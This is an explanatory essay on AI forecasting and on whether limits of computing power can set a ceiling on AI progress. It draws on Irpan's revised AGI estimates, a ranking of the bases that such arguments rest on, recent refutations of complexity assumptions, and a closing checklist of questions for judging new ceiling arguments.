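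Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, sometimes in the same survey. Levermore (2023) compared experts' forecasts from 2016 with later progress and judged that AI had advanced faster than they expected in writing text and code, but more slowly in robotics and game playing. No single correction, such as taking ten years off every sceptical forecast, would have fixed both errors.

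Armstrong and Sotala offer a more useful test than counting failures. They distinguish "grind", progress that comes predictably from money and effort, from "insight", which depends on new ideas. Forecasters who expect AI to arrive when computers match the brain are treating it as grind, and many of them never showed that no new ideas were needed. As an example of a problem where nobody could predict when it would be solved, Armstrong and Sotala chose the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved 14 years later.

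The argument that limited computing power will keep AI from becoming a concern holds only if no new idea will greatly reduce the computation AI needs. Its supporters have to show why none will.

### How one researcher changed his mind

Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who has worked on robots, has given an unusually clear account of how his view of computing power's importance changed. He defined AGI as AI that matches or beats people at almost all economically valuable work. In 2015 he guessed that half of the progress towards AGI would come from computing power and half from better algorithms. He raised computing power's share to 65 percent in 2020 and about 80 percent in 2024.

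In 2020 he gave AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2035, and in 2024 he moved that date to 2028. He left his 50 percent date at 2045 and his 90 percent date at 2070. He reasoned that AGI would not take very long if larger models kept improving, but would take a long time if they stopped. The success of larger models made an early date more likely without ruling out a late one.

His account also contains evidence that algorithms improved. In 2020 he had thought it would be very hard to get a program that predicts the next word to follow a user's intentions. Developers did it by training models further on examples of instructions and answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and this training did better than one with 175 billion parameters without it, while using less than a hundredth of the computation to write each word.

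Irpan called his split between computing power and algorithms, which gave computing power 80 percent, a "horrid simplification" because each helps the other. The growth rates that Astral Codex Ten took from Epoch AI suggest a more even split, with computing power responsible for about 54 percent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Irpan's figure is better evidence of how strongly larger models had impressed one well-informed researcher than of how much they had contributed.

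### What a ceiling rests on

An argument's basis is a better guide to its reliability than the number of similar arguments that have failed. The table ranks four kinds of basis from strongest to weakest.

| Foundation | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A physical law | Landauer's minimum heat for erasing a bit | The limit is usually far above existing machines |
| A measured growth rate | Krauss's three-year doubling in energy efficiency | The rate can change, or describe the wrong thing |
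| A budget | Carey's $20 billion for one experiment | Someone may decide to pay more |
| A guess at the computation a task needs | Dettmers's 10^21 FLOP/s for a brain | Nobody has proved that less is not enough |

Engineers can't exceed a physical limit, but they may still be far from it. If each 8-bit operation erased eight bits at Landauer's minimum energy, the Colossus 2 data centre could perform 13 million times as many operations on the same power. Closing that gap would take 47 years if efficiency kept doubling every two years. Practical problems may stop engineers much sooner, as leaking transistors stopped them from lowering voltages, but then the argument depends on those problems and not on Landauer's principle.

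Growth rates are less certain than physical laws, but they can be checked against new data every year. Armstrong and Sotala point to research showing that experts judge best when they quickly find out whether they were right, which forecasters of AGI never do. Even a small error in a growth rate compounds, though. After ten years, Cotra's 1.3-fold annual gain from algorithms and the measured threefold gain differ by a factor of more than 4,000.

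Budgets depend on what people expect to earn. In 2020 Irpan imagined an AI product so useful that its income would pay for larger models, which would make the product better. He thought this unlikely because many things had to go right. By 2024 ChatGPT and its competitors had brought billions of dollars into the industry. A forecaster who treats a company's current budget as fixed assumes that AI will not become much more valuable.

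Estimates of how much computation intelligence needs are the weakest basis for an argument because nobody has proven a minimum. The brain is proof only that some amount is enough. Proving a minimum would require an exact definition of the task, and nobody has one for intelligence.

### A trusted assumption that fell

Even with exact definitions, computer scientists find it very hard to prove how much computation a problem needs. In the 3-SAT problem, a computer gets a list of conditions, each involving three variables, and must decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables meets them all. Trying every combination of n variables takes up to 2^n attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. If they were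 right, a better method could slow the growth in steps, but the growth would still be exponential.

Most experts believed the hypothesis. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow admitted that nobody could be completely confident of a stronger version, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. His co-blogger Bill Gasarch called the hypothesis and two similar assumptions "widely believed" in a note from about 2024. He had little evidence for them except that many people had looked for faster methods and failed.

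Gasarch published the note in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), after all three assumptions had been refuted in October. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT requires at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's method solves 3-SAT in a number of steps whose exponent grows roughly as n × log log n / √(log n). This grows more slowly than n, so no fixed c satisfies the hypothesis.

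Anthropic refuted the other two. One concerned finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers. Experts thought this took about n² steps, but Anthropic's method takes about n^1.9992.

These results save almost no computation in practice. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (conditions), far more than any computer could store. For a list of a billion numbers, going from n² to n^1.9992 steps saves less than 2 percent of the time, even if each step takes no longer than before.

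The refutation therefore doesn't show that AI needs less computation than people thought, but it does show that a long search for faster methods can prove little. Experts trusted a false assumption about an exactly defined problem for 27 years. Estimates of the computation needed for intelligence deserve less confidence than experts had in that assumption, because nobody has defined intelligence exactly.

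Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a task needs at least a certain amount of computation. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof that multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. The proof covers methods built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, but not those that work on individual bits.

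The proven minimum number of multiplications needed to multiply two grids of numbers doesn't set a floor for AI, even though neural networks spend most of their computation on such grids. For grids with 10,000 rows, the ordinary method uses 10^12 multiplications, 2,000 times the proven minimum. Engineers can also use smaller grids, accept approximate answers or design a program that needs fewer multiplications. The proof covers only one operation, and nobody knows how many times an intelligent machine has to perform it.

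Computational Complexity suggested replacing the refuted assumptions with weaker ones. For the three-number problem, the new limit might be n^1.5, at least until AI finds a faster method. Supporters of a failed compute ceiling can likewise propose a weaker one, which is more likely to hold but rules out less.

### Questions for a new ceiling argument

1. What would the limit prevent? A limit on machines that can do everything a person can may leave plenty of room for machines that can attack a hospital's computers.
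2. Does the limit apply to training a model, running one copy or running thousands? These can differ by many orders of magnitude.
3. Which part of the argument has the weakest foundation? Exact physics adds little certainty if the forecaster has to combine it with a guess about the brain.
4. Which number affects the date most? A critic known as Nostalgebraist, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, warned that Cotra's complicated model depended on one or two numbers. He mentioned algorithmic progress, which she had studied least and which turned out to be her largest error.
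5. Who would profit from getting round the limit, and how much could they pay?
6. What would the same method have predicted ten years ago? If it would have ruled out something that has since happened, its supporters need to explain what has changed.
7. What should happen in the next year or two if the argument is right? A forecast that nobody can check before 2078 gives its author no chance to learn from mistakes.
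8. Can its supporters answer the best case against it? Irpan tested his doubts by assuming that AGI was near, describing the most likely way it could happen and then trying to refute his own story. By 2024 he was finding this increasingly hard.
9. If the argument is wrong, what follows? The failure of one ceiling doesn't show that AGI is near, since something else may delay it. Astral Codex Ten uses the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the opposite mistake, in which people decide that because a forecast is uncertain, they have nothing to worry about.
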